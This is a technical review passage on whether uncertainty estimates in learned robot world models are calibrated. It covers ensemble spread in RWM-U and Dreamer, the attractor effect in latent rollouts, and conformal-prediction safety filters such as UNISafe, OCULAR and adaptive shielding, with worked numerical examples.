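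With the released model, coverage at one standard deviation was within ten percentage points of 68% at all six lengths tested. At 100 steps, coverage at two standard deviations was still only 84% instead of 95%, because very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. A safety margin of two rescaled standard deviations would therefore be too small in about 16% of cases, more than three times the nominal 5%.

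The results were worse on episodes not used to train the model or fit the multiplier. When Singh checked each combination of multiplier, test unit and length separately, only 72 of 180 were within the accepted range, even though total coverage over 100 steps was 67%, which looks nearly perfect. Multipliers fitted to one model also did not transfer to another, so engineers have to refit them after every change to the network. Rescaling did not change how the penalties ranked whole rollouts, so it corrects only their size.

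Rescaling uncertainty estimates can help even when their exact size is not guaranteed. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) divides an ensemble's disagreement by a high quantile of its errors on held-out data, so that the same settings suit different tasks. Upadhyay describes this as a global scale, not a guarantee for each state. Without the rescaling, the score on one hopping task fell from 59.3 to 16.1. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single run, and the main results list 101.6, not 59.3, for the full method on the same task.

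### From one step to the cost of an episode

All the results so far concern the robot's predicted state, but a cost limit applies to the total cost of an episode. A spread that is too wide or too narrow can affect the predicted cost as well as the margin.

Suppose the robot incurs one point of cost for every step on which it tilts more than 10 degrees. The model predicts a tilt of 8 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 at each of 100 steps. The 10-degree threshold is four standard deviations above the prediction, so the predicted chance of crossing it is about 0.003% per step and the expected total cost is 0.003. If the correct standard deviation is 6.6 times larger, the chance is 27% per step and the expected total cost is 27, which is above the cost limit of 25.

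Calibration prevents this kind of error in principle. Malik and colleagues prove for discrete systems that a calibrated model gives the correct average reward for a policy, and the same proof works for a cost. But they define calibration for one distribution of states and actions, and a different policy can produce a different distribution.

The theorem also concerns only the average, and an accurate average does not give the right margin around it. Suppose the model predicts the cost of every step, and each prediction has a calibrated error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors at any two steps have correlation $\rho$, the total error over $n$ steps has standard deviation

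$$\sigma\sqrt{n\,\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)}.$$

Over 100 steps, the standard deviation of the total error is $10\sigma$ if the errors are independent, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. If every step has the same error, there is no cancellation and the standard deviation is $100\sigma$. The table applies the formula to the running example, with a predicted cost of 19, a limit of 25 and a multiplier of 2. The one-step standard deviation is 0.25, which gives the usual spread of 2.5 when the errors are independent.

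| Correlation between errors | Spread of the episode cost | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10\sigma$ = 2.5 | 24.0 | accept |
| 0.01 | $14\sigma$ = 3.5 | 26.1 | reject |
| 0.1 | $33\sigma$ = 8.3 | 35.5 | reject |
| 1 | $100\sigma$ = 25 | 69.0 | reject |

A correlation of 0.01 is enough to change the decision. A one-step calibration test would give the same result in every row, because 68% of the individual errors lie within $\sigma$ in each case. If the errors are fully shared but an engineer assumes they are independent, the interval for the episode cost is ten times too narrow, so an interval meant to contain the true cost 68% of the time would contain it only 8% of the time.

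Epistemic errors are likely to be shared across steps, because they come from the same wrong weights. Noise is closer to independent. A method that mixes the two in one predicted distribution and draws a new random value from it at every step treats all the uncertainty as noise. Malik and colleagues build their rollouts this way on the control tasks, so their recalibrated one-step predictions could still give intervals for the total that are much too narrow.

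RWM-U and the method of Ma and colleagues apply a penalty at every step, which adds the spreads directly. Over 100 steps this gives $100\sigma$, which is the correct margin if the error in the per-step cost is fully shared, and too cautious if the errors are independent. It can still be too small when errors in the state carry over. For the robot that moves 0.9 units per step, the position is wrong by 0.1 after one step and by 10 after 100. If the cost of a step equals the position, the errors add up to 5,050 times the one-step error. This is the worst pattern, and Lu and colleagues found that real rollouts often behave better, with sudden large errors from which the model later recovers.

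With an ensemble, engineers can avoid assuming a value for $\rho$ by running each member through the whole episode on its own predictions, adding up its costs, and taking the standard deviation of the members' totals. An error that one member repeats at every step then accumulates in that member's total. The standard deviation doesn't capture errors that all the members share, whether over one step or a whole episode.

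The direct check is to compare predicted and recorded costs for whole episodes. This gives only one error per episode, so it needs far more data than a one-step test. Suppose an interval that should cover 95% of episodes covers only 84%. A test with 20 episodes would still have about a 15% chance of showing at most one miss, as expected from a correct interval.

Singh could not make the same comparison for RWM-U's predicted rewards because the reward depends on the robot's commanded walking speed, which the released recordings do not include. Engineers who want to test a cost model this way have to record every quantity the cost depends on, including the commands.

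## Image-based world models whose uncertainty falls while error grows

RWM-U predicts physical quantities that engineers can measure on the robot. A robot that relies on camera images needs a model that learns its own compact description of the scene and predicts how that description changes. Any safety margin then depends on the model's uncertainty about that description.

### Training a policy on imagined episodes

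The best-known models of this kind belong to the Dreamer family, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and predicting whole images step by step is impractical. Dreamer compresses the images seen so far into a much smaller internal state $z_t$, which researchers call a latent state, so the model is called a latent world model. It has four parts:

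- The encoder computes the internal state from the previous state, the last action and the new image.
- The transition model predicts the internal state from the previous state and the last action, without the image.
- The decoder reconstructs the image from the internal state.
- The reward model predicts the reward from the internal state.

Training maximises the following quantity, summed over all recorded steps:

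$$\underbrace{\log p(o_t \mid z_t)}_{\text{reconstruction}} - \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)}_{\text{gap between encoder and transition model}}$$

Here $o_t$ is the image and $a_{t-1}$ the last action. The first term favours internal states from which the decoder can rebuild the image. The second penalises the difference between the state the transition model predicts ($p$) and the state the encoder computes using the image ($q$).

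After this training, the transition model can run without images. Dreamer starts imagined rollouts from recorded states and lets the policy choose the actions. It improves the policy on these rollouts, uses the new policy to collect more real data, and repeats. To handle a cost limit, engineers can add a network that predicts cost from the internal state.

That network can use only what the internal state retains. Wang and colleagues warn that compression can merge or discard information about hazards. Two situations may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the system needs to know to act safely.

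### A spread for the internal state

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) adds an ensemble to Dreamer. Several small networks learn to predict the next internal state from the current one and the action, and the variance of their predictions measures the uncertainty. This variance serves as a reward for exploration, so that the system seeks out situations the model knows little about. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (2020) does the opposite and subtracts the disagreement from the imagined reward. In both methods, agreement shows that the networks have learned how the model's internal states follow one another. Researchers usually assume it is also evidence that the predictions match the real system. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption.

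### Spread and error on four simulated robots

The experiments used Dreamer agents on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move forward. Each agent trained for a million steps, with five random seeds per task. An ensemble of five networks predicted the next internal state without influencing the agent's training.

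To measure the true error, they trained an extra decoder that converts the internal state into the robot's physical state, except for the distance travelled. They then placed the simulated robot in the same starting state, replayed the actions from the imagined rollout, and took the average absolute difference between predicted and actual body positions. The extra decoder had almost no effect on the agents' performance.

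For every trained agent, Berger and colleagues used ensemble disagreement to choose ten familiar and ten unfamiliar starting states, and ran ten 50-step rollouts from each. They compared imagined rollouts with one-step predictions that started from an internal state updated with the latest image.

The predictions that used images stayed accurate from familiar starting states. From unfamiliar ones, their error was high at first and fell as more images arrived. In the imagined rollouts, the error kept growing in both cases, but the spread stayed low from familiar states, and from unfamiliar ones it started high and quickly dropped to the same low level.

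The decoder does not reconstruct physical states very well, so some of the measured error may come from it. But it gave accurate positions when images kept updating the internal state, so the decoder does not explain why the error grew without images.

The choice of starting states may explain part of the early drop in spread, because states picked for unusually high disagreement tend to show less of it a few steps later through regression to the mean. But an earlier version of the paper reports the same pattern with unfamiliar states designed by hand, such as a walker lying on its back. Selection also cannot explain why the spread stayed low while the error kept growing.

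Berger and colleagues also compared predicted rewards with the rewards the same actions earned in the simulator, using 1,000 starting states per trained agent. Predictions that used images were accurate, but those from imagined rollouts were consistently too high. This is the more serious error for training, because the policy learns from the imagined rewards.

### How imagined rollouts return to familiar states

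The proposed cause is an attractor effect, in which the transition model moves unfamiliar internal states toward ones that were common in training. The ensemble's predictions agree for those common states, so their spread falls, although the real system may be in a very different state.

Suppose a robot's internal state is only its tilt in degrees. In the training data the robot nearly always kept its balance, so the transition model has learned that the tilt halves at every step. Then a push tilts the robot by 40 degrees, too far for it to recover. Its real tilt grows by 20% per step until it lies on the ground at 90 degrees. The ensemble has two members, one multiplying the tilt by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, so their spread is always a tenth of the tilt they start from.

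| Step | Imagined tilt | Spread | True tilt | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 48 | 28 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 58 | 48 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 69 | 64 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 83 | 80 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.25 | 90 | 89 |

The members can predict what usually happens to a robot that tilts by 2.5 degrees, so their spread at step 5 is correct for that state. The real robot, however, is in a different state. Disagreement measures uncertainty about the next step from a given state (local uncertainty), but a safety decision needs the uncertainty about the whole trajectory, including whether the rollout has reached the right state.

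Running each member on its own predictions helped with RWM-U but does not help here. After five steps, the two members would predict tilts of 0.4 and 3.1 degrees, and in both predictions the robot has regained its balance.

When a model predicts physical states directly, its errors usually push the rollout into increasingly unfamiliar states, where the ensemble members disagree more. This is consistent with Singh's finding that RWM-U's spread was far too small but still ranked errors well. Berger and colleagues illustrate the contrast with Dreamer using a state-predicting model of a similar running robot. From an unfamiliar start, that model's predictions became unstable, while Dreamer's trajectory joined the common pattern of movement. This was not a controlled comparison, because the two models learned in different simulators and their starting states were chosen differently.

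The evidence for the attractor is mostly visual. Berger and colleagues projected the internal states onto two dimensions, drew arrows showing the average movement between steps, and added example trajectories. This projection discards most dimensions, so two states that look close in the picture may be far apart. The measurements of error, spread and reward do not depend on the pictures, but the explanation for them partly does. Berger and colleagues leave a formal description of the attractor to future work. They suspect it comes from how these models learn their internal states, in which case a better uncertainty estimate alone would not remove it. In the journal version, they write more cautiously than before that the attractor regions "appear to" coincide with high rewards.

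### The hazard disappears from the predicted cost

Suppose the made-up robot gets one penalty point for each step on which it tilts more than 10 degrees, with a limit of 25 points over 100 steps. In the imagined episode it gets 1 point, because it exceeds 10 degrees only at the first step. Adding two spreads to every predicted tilt raises the total to 2, so the rule accepts the policy. The real robot spends the whole episode tilted or on the ground and gets 100 points, four times the limit.

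A larger multiplier does not solve this. The margin would have to be 35 spreads wide at step 5, and about 1,300 at step 10, to allow for a tilt above 10 degrees. Longer rollouts make the problem worse, because the imagined robot spends more of the episode in states well represented in the ensemble's training data.

Berger and colleagues measured rewards and did not test a cost model, so this extension to costs is an inference. It assumes that familiar states are safe, which is likely when the training data come mostly from a competent policy. If most of the recorded episodes had ended in falls, imagined rollouts might drift toward falls, and the predicted cost would be too high.

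The safety proof of Wendl and colleagues can also cover systems that learn their costs as part of a world model, but it then assumes that predictions of both the cost and the next state are calibrated. A model whose estimated uncertainty shrinks while its error grows does not satisfy this assumption.

### Other tests of uncertainty in latent models

*Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) tested DreamerV2 models on 1,024 states from a walker that moved at random. A model trained only on expert walking was considerably less uncertain about these states than models trained on data from weaker policies, when it should have been the most uncertain. Even the local uncertainty was wrong, before any rollout began. The paper suggests this may be because the ensemble predicted only the random part of the internal state, not the part that carries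 the model's memory. Berger and colleagues' ensemble did predict the memory part, but its spread still failed to track the error over long rollouts.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, compared many uncertainty estimates on four world models. They started imagined rollouts from real states and replaced the policy's actions with random ones. The table shows the uncertainty under random actions divided by the uncertainty under the original actions, so 1 means the random actions did not change the uncertainty. Each cell gives the ratio for a latent ensemble, then for their own method, LucidWM.

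| World model | Walker | Cheetah | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1.04 / 1.30 | 1.04 / 2.33 | 0.91 / 1.33 |
| R2-Dreamer | 1.33 / 3.11 | 1.04 / 2.76 | 0.96 / 1.53 |
| EMERALD | 1.53 / 3.13 | 1.72 / 3.67 | 1.34 / 2.06 |
| OC-STORM | 4.18 / 5.62 | 2.18 / 4.30 | 0.86 / 2.29 |

The latent ensemble barely responded to random actions in DreamerV3 but responded strongly on two of three tasks in OC-STORM, which predicts internal states with a transformer instead of a recurrent network. Ensemble disagreement can therefore be useful in some latent models, although a response to random actions does not show that the disagreement is the right size.

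These rollouts behaved differently from those of Berger and colleagues. In a related test with random actions, the imagined states moved away from the familiar ones until they were twice as far from them as any experienced state was from its neighbours. An unmodified model's uncertainty, computed with the formula that LucidWM uses, did not rise. Berger and colleagues let the policy choose the actions, and a policy trained to keep a robot upright may help steer imagined rollouts back to familiar states. Uncertainty in a latent model can therefore fail either because the rollout returns to familiar states or because it leaves them and the estimate does not rise.

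A third failure occurs when the world has changed but the images look familiar. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a DreamerV3 model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Ensemble disagreement stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. No ensemble member had trained on data from the slippery zone, so they all made the same error. On a more complex robot arm, disagreement crossed the threshold so often that the arm stalled.

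There is some evidence that uncertainty can grow with error. In a driving model, *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) found that the average reward error rose from 0.855 at the first imagined step to 3.698 at the fifth, and that the variance of the predicted rewards also rose. But the variance may have risen only because the imagined situations became more varied, and five steps are a tenth of the length that Berger and colleagues tested.

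### Carrying early doubt through the rollout

In the tilting robot example, the spread was largest at the first step, but later steps did not carry that warning forward. A margin can preserve it by summing the spreads along the rollout. This running total approaches 8 degrees, so a margin of twice the total adds as much as 16 degrees to the imagined tilt, and the robot counts as tilted at every step. The predicted cost is then 100, and the rule rejects the policy. This works only because the cost threshold is low, since the total is still far smaller than the true error of about 90 degrees.

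Wen and colleagues carry doubt forward by multiplication. LucidWM trains the transition model to report how much evidence $S$ it has for each prediction, and defines the doubt as

$$u = \frac{W}{W+S},$$

where $W = 2$ is a fixed prior weight. A standard DreamerV3 model in effect claims $S = 198$ for every transition, a doubt of 1%, even for transitions that never occurred in training. LucidWM adds a training term that pulls the evidence toward zero unless recorded transitions support it. The trust in an imagined step is roughly the product of $1-u$ over all the steps so far. If the first step has a doubt of 50%, trust stays at about half or below for the rest of the rollout, however familiar the later states look.

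Discarding the fifth of imagined steps with the lowest trust removed 32% of the prediction error on the cheetah task with image inputs, compared with 19% when the choice used only the uncertainty at the current step. Much of the gain came from discarding later steps, which are usually less accurate, and discarding the latest steps regardless of trust worked about as well. Among steps at the same depth, discarding by trust still removed up to 23% of the error on three control tasks. In a maze with repainted walls, an agent that turned around when its uncertainty stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362, but this was a single demonstration. None of these tests had a cost limit.

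LucidWM gives untrusted rewards no weight when it compares plans. Doing the same with costs would be dangerous, because it would lower the predicted cost of doubtful plans. A cost model should instead assign the maximum cost to the untrusted share. With trust at 0.5 throughout and a maximum cost of one point per step, the tilting robot's predicted cost over 100 steps would be about 50, which is above the limit.

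Other proposals change how a rollout proceeds or when to stop relying on it. *ELVIS* (2026) sets how far ahead to look using several networks that estimate the value of imagined states. These networks evaluate only the imagined state, so their estimates may agree for a familiar state even if the rollout should never have reached it. *Koopman Dreamer* (2026) limits how much a small error in the internal state can grow from one step to the next, and proves a bound on rollout error under local assumptions. But the bound compares two trajectories inside the model. Our made-up transition model, which halves every tilt, also shrinks small errors, and in doing so erases the difference between a falling robot and an upright one.

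*MEND* (2026) calls a predicted state hallucinated if the real system could not reach it from the current state with the chosen action. This is a better test than whether the state looks plausible, because an upright robot looks plausible even when it could not have reached that position. But the method also corrects suspicious predictions by moving them toward valid internal states. If its detector missed a jump to an unreachable state, this kind of correction could strengthen the drift toward familiar states.

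Cao and Bansal replace the ensemble with the distance between the predicted internal state and the one the encoder computes from the next image. This error rose sharply in the slippery zone, early enough for a backup policy to steer the car away. The check needs the real next image, so it can detect model errors during an episode but cannot be used to approve a policy that has never run.

Engineers can make the same comparison on recordings before deployment. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) measures the distance between the imagined state and the state computed from the true observation at each depth, on a scale where 1 is the average distance between unrelated states. Its training method, which also penalises errors in decoded rollouts, reduced this drift somewhat at medium depths. A test for the attractor effect has to include recordings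 that start in unfamiliar states, such as a robot that is already falling. Engineers can create these starts safely in a simulator, as Berger and colleagues did with the walker on its back, but on a real robot they may have to rely on the few accidents they have recorded.

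## Conformal prediction for learned dynamics: the guarantee and its conditions

Singh's rescaled error bars had roughly the right coverage over 100 steps, but no theorem guaranteed it. Conformal prediction also sizes intervals from past errors, and a theorem guarantees their coverage. The guarantee holds for any model, however inaccurate, and the engineer need not supply a kernel, a prior or a norm bound. It requires new cases to resemble the recorded ones, and a learning system can break this condition by changing its policy.

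### The quantile rule

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which has four steps.

1. Train the model, then leave it unchanged.
2. Choose a score that measures how wrong a prediction is, such as the absolute error.
3. Compute the score for $n$ recorded cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
4. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest, $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and $\alpha$ is the accepted miss rate. The interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus $\hat q$.

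With 99 calibration errors and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error of a cost model is 4 points, the interval for a new episode with a predicted cost of 19 is 15 to 23.

If $k$ is larger than $n$, no recorded error is large enough, so the interval has to be infinite. A finite interval therefore needs $(n+1)\alpha \ge 1$, which for a miss rate of 0.001 means at least 999 calibration errors.

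The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. If the 99 old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, then the new error has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and therefore at most $\hat q$. Independent draws from any single distribution are exchangeable.

The 95% is marginal coverage, an average over both new cases and the sets of calibration errors the engineer might have collected. It also depends on step 1. Upadhyay recomputes a conformal threshold while the networks are still training, and notes that the coverage guarantee holds when the threshold is computed but not throughout training.

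### A filter that avoids unfamiliar predictions

Prediction intervals are awkward for image-based world models, because the internal state has hundreds of dimensions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) instead uses conformal prediction to decide when a model's prediction is too unfamiliar to trust. Its method, UNISafe, is a safety filter that checks each action another policy proposes and replaces it if necessary.

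They illustrate the problem with a simulated car whose world model was trained without examples of the car entering a forbidden zone. When the model simulates the car driving into the zone, the car jumps to a safe place in the next frame. A filter that relies on such rollouts will approve the action. Berger and colleagues found a similar return to familiar states in Dreamer.

Seo and colleagues build UNISafe as follows.

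1. They train a Dreamer world model on recorded trajectories, along with a classifier that recognises failures from the internal state.
2. They freeze this model and train a separate ensemble of five or ten networks to predict the next internal state from the current state and action. Each network $\hat f_k$ outputs a normal distribution. The disagreement score is

$$u = H_2\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \hat f_k\Big) - \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H_2\big(\hat f_k\big), \qquad H_2(p) = -\log\int p(z)^2\,dz.$$

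3. They use conformal prediction on held-out trajectories to choose a threshold $\hat\epsilon$ for this score.
4. They count a state as a failure if the classifier does, or if the score of the transition leading to it exceeds $\hat\epsilon$.
5. In imagined rollouts, they train a backup policy that avoids both kinds of failure as well as it can, and a safety value that estimates how close to failure the robot will come under that policy.
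6. During operation, the robot carries out the proposed action if the safety value of the predicted next state is high enough. Otherwise it takes the backup action. In an extended version, the robot stops and waits for a person if the score of the backup action is also above $\hat\epsilon$.

Like the entropy formula, the score is the total uncertainty minus the average uncertainty of the members. It uses a different entropy because ordinary entropy has no exact formula for a mixture of normal distributions.

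The safety value depends on the worst moment of a rollout, so a single doubtful step counts against the whole rollout, even if later states look familiar. This keeps the early warning that was lost in the tilting robot example. It does not help when disagreement is low from the start while the error grows, a case Berger and colleagues also observed.

### What the threshold covers

The steps of one trajectory depend on each other, so they are not exchangeable. Seo and colleagues therefore treat each trajectory as a single case. Its score is the 95th percentile of its step scores, and they apply the quantile rule to these trajectory scores. For a new trajectory from the same source as the old ones, this gives

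$$\mathbb{P}\big[\text{at least 95\% of its steps have } u \le \hat\epsilon\,\big] \ge 95\%.$$

Using the highest score in each trajectory would have covered every step, but it gave thresholds so high that many unfamiliar transitions passed.

The statement limits false alarms on familiar trajectories, but it does not limit how many unfamiliar transitions score below the threshold, and it contains no probability of harm. It would hold even if the score were a random number unrelated to the robot, in which case 95% of familiar steps would fall below the threshold, and so would 95% of steps toward an accident. The ability to detect danger comes entirely from the ensemble. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, disagreement stayed low until the car hit an obstacle, so even a perfectly calibrated threshold would not have helped.

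Familiar transitions rarely score above the threshold, but Seo and colleagues are wrong to also conclude from this that transitions above it can be "reliably classified" as unfamiliar. Suppose one transition in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the threshold flags all of these, along with 5% of the familiar ones. Only about 2% of the flagged transitions are then unfamiliar. For a safety filter, these false alarms waste time more than they reduce safety, but they make a flag weak evidence of danger.

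The calibration sets were also small. Seo and colleagues used 500 trajectories for the simulated car, 100 for a simulated robot arm and 30 for a real one. For the real arm, they also lowered both levels from 95% to 90%. With 30 trajectories, the threshold is the 28th smallest score. Coverage averages 90% across possible calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and a given set has a 4% chance of producing coverage below 80%.

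### Results in simulation and on a robot

In the first test with the simulated car, the forbidden region lay along two edges of the map, and all 1,000 training trajectories stayed out of it. With the calibrated threshold, the filter classified 5% of unsafe states as safe and rejected 7% of safe states. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter classified 56% of unsafe states as safe. When they lowered it by 0.3, the filter rejected 15% of safe states. Calibration found a good threshold here, but the test favored the method because the dangerous region was also the unfamiliar one.

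In a second test, the car had to avoid an obstacle in the middle of the map, and the training data included 50 random trajectories, a few of which entered unsafe states. The filter accepted 30% of unsafe states without the uncertainty threshold and 5% with it. The two versions were equally accurate with 1,000 random trajectories, so the threshold mattered only where the data had gaps.

The simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results for 1,000 random starting conditions.

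| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time | Steps the filter changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, variance of the mean predictions as score | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

Seo and colleagues report that UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but the variant in the last row failed slightly less often by blocking the task much more often. They call that variant's score "total uncertainty", although it is the variance of the means, which is the epistemic term in the law of total variance.

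The 20% failure rate is four times the 5% used in calibration. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the 5% did not refer to failures. UNISafe still halved the failure rate, and when the blocks varied in size, weight and friction, it cut failures from 52% to 22%.

Seo and colleagues compared the UNISafe filter with the penalty approach used in many other systems. A policy trained on the same recordings, with disagreement subtracted from its reward, failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% when the blocks varied. Adding the filter reduced these failure rates to 26% and 36%. A penalty lets a policy accept more uncertainty for more reward, while the filter treats too much uncertainty as a failure.

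On a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower, with the tower laid out as in training. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the filter that accounted only for recorded failures, and in 8% with UNISafe. They say that only one component of UNISafe has a statistical guarantee, and that UNISafe assumes a familiar, safe starting state and no unknown disturbances.

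### When a new policy changes the mix of cases

The theorem allows all the misses to fall in one region. Suppose they fall on a slippery part of the floor, which supplies 5% of the calibration cases and where the model's error is always larger than $\hat q$. A new policy that spent half its time there would cut coverage from 95% to 50%, as in the example near the start, and one that spent 90% of its time there would cut it to 10%.

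If the new policy meets no kind of case more than $M$ times as often as it appears in the calibration data, the miss rate is at most $M\alpha$. In the example, $M$ is 50% divided by 5%, or 10, and the miss rate reaches its limit of 10 × 5% = 50%. An engineer who knew $M$ could keep 95% coverage after the change by calibrating with $\alpha = 0.005$, which takes at least 199 errors. But nobody knows $M$ before running the policy, and $M$ is infinite if the policy reaches a state that the old data never contained.

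On the block task, the UNISafe filter replaced more than a third of the proposed actions, so the trajectories it produced were not exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. Even the guaranteed false-alarm rate may not hold while the filter is active.

*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) measured this kind of failure by simulating a small robot on four maps with normal and slippery ground. On slippery ground the robot moves and speeds up 1.3 times as much as the model predicts. With one threshold for all ground and a target of 90%, coverage was 100% on normal ground and between 62% and 72% on slippery ground. The prediction regions on normal ground were typically 40 to 53 times larger than necessary.

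### Separate thresholds for separate groups

Coverage at every input would prevent this, but the impossibility results mentioned earlier, which go back to Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014), show that it can't be guaranteed without assumptions about the system. The calibration data almost never contain the same input twice, so they can't rule out that the system behaves differently at a particular input.

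An engineer can get coverage for each of a fixed number of groups by dividing the inputs into groups without looking at the calibration errors, then applying the quantile rule within each group. If a new policy only changes how often each group occurs, coverage stays at the target. In the slippery floor example, the slippery part would have its own, larger $\hat q$, and crossing it more often would not reduce coverage.

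Marques and Berenson learn the groups from camera images, so that the robot can use experience from one place in another. Their method, OCULAR, turns each image into a map of the ground ahead and compresses the map to six numbers. A decision tree uses these numbers, the robot's velocity and its action to separate cases with large errors from cases with small ones. They train the tree on 70% of the recorded data and use the remaining 30% to set the threshold for each group.

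| Method (target 90%) | Coverage, normal ground | Coverage, slippery ground |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 90% | 6% |
| One threshold | 100% | 62–72% |
| OCULAR | 91% | 91–94% |

OCULAR achieved this without data from the test map. It reached all its goals without a collision in all 30 planning runs on each map. The robot with a single threshold never did, because its regions were so large that every plan appeared to end in a collision. An earlier method by the same researchers was equally successful, but it needs data from the test map.

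The guarantee assumes that the robot has driven on similar ground before, and that ice is equally slippery everywhere. It also holds only for the next step. When the robot plans further ahead, it has to use its own map to reconstruct what the camera would see, and Marques and Berenson make no theoretical claim for those steps. Covering the next state 90% of the time does not mean that 90% of runs will be safe. A run took about 180 to 280 steps, so a region with exactly 90% coverage would miss the next state 18 to 28 times per run, although misses caused no collisions in the experiments.

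Coverage is still an average within each group. The planner prefers actions with low predicted uncertainty, so it may favour the part of a group where the threshold is too small. The coverage figures do not show whether this happens, because Marques and Berenson measured coverage on a regular grid of positions, speeds and actions, similar to the calibration data. They also found that some settings of the image encoder and the tree produce groups with too little coverage.

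Smaller groups reduce the problem but need more data in total. At a miss rate of 0.001, each group needs its own 999 errors, so 20 groups need almost 20,000. These errors are hardest to collect on the most dangerous ground.

### Reweighting the old errors

Tibshirani, Barber and other statisticians proposed a different repair in 2019. It weights each calibration error by the ratio of new to old input densities, which measures how much more often the new policy encounters that kind of input. The quantile rule then uses these weighted errors, plus an infinite error that has the new case's own weight.

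Suppose that 5 of 99 calibration errors come from the slippery part of the floor, and the new policy spends half its time there. Each of the 5 gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each of the other 94 gets 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, so the weights add up to about 99.5. A new case on the slippery part adds an infinite error with a weight of 10, which brings the total to 109.5. A finite 95% interval would need the recorded errors to carry at least 95% of that total, or 104, so the interval is infinite. This is correct, because five cases are too few to support a 95% interval there. About 190 calibration errors in the same proportions would give a finite interval.

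This reweighting only works if the ratio is known. For a policy that has never run, the new density depends on where the policy will take the system. An engineer could estimate it by running the policy in the learned model, but the interval is needed because that model has errors. If the old data contain nothing from a region, its ratio is infinite and there are no errors to reweight.

Estimating densities from images is also hard. Seo and colleagues tried a density estimate in place of ensemble disagreement. On the simulated car, the filter accepted 44% of unsafe states when it used a density over internal states alone, and 12% when they also adjusted for the action. With ensemble disagreement, it accepted 5%.

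### Adjusting the margin during operation

Online methods give up the attempt to predict the shift and correct the interval as errors come in. In the version that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, the working miss rate $\alpha_t$ changes after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \mathrm{miss}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{miss}_t$ is 1 if the last outcome fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a step size. With a target of 5% and $\eta = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so 19 hits undo one miss. The long-run miss rate therefore settles at 5% even if the conditions keep changing.

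If the robot enters the slippery region with $\alpha_t = 0.05$ and every interval misses, $\alpha_t$ falls below zero after at most six misses and the next interval includes everything. Six misses may be harmless for a delivery robot in an empty corridor, but the correction comes too late if one miss can injure someone. Marques and Berenson add that such guarantees hold only in the long run and do not depend on the input, so the misses can still cluster in the worst places.

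*Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* (Kwon, Topcu and colleagues, 2025) uses adaptive conformal prediction for robots whose hidden properties, such as friction or mass, change between episodes. Its model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance, with weights estimated from recent steps by least squares. When the robot gets close to an obstacle, the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the distance to the obstacle after each, and subtracts a margin based on the conformal bound. It then chooses at random among the safest actions for which the remaining distance is large enough. If there are none, it takes the sampled action with the largest predicted distance.

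They prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the miss rate of the conformal bound, 2% in their experiments, and $\bar\epsilon$ is the share of steps on which the shield finds no safe action. If it always finds one, the bound is 20 violations per 1,000 steps. With a cost of one point per violation and a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, this is acceptable. If the shield fails to find a safe action on just 1% of steps, the bound rises to about 30. The theorem doesn't limit $\bar\epsilon$, which depends on the robot, the obstacles and the policy.

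The proof requires that the distance to danger change only gradually with the state and that hidden properties stay fixed within an episode. The shield collects its calibration errors during the first 100 steps of each episode, when the robot has no conformal margin to protect it. Kwon and colleagues argue that these errors are exchangeable with later ones because the physics doesn't change. Seo and colleagues reject exchangeability between steps of the same trajectory, and they have the better argument. If a robot starts slowly and then speeds up, the physics stays the same, but the model's errors may be much larger at high speed.

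The online correction partly makes up for this. When the shield finds a safe action, a violation can occur only if the conformal bound misses. Limiting the long-run share of misses therefore limits the long-run share of these violations, wherever the misses occur. This suits a limit on average cost over long operation but gives little protection in a short first trial.

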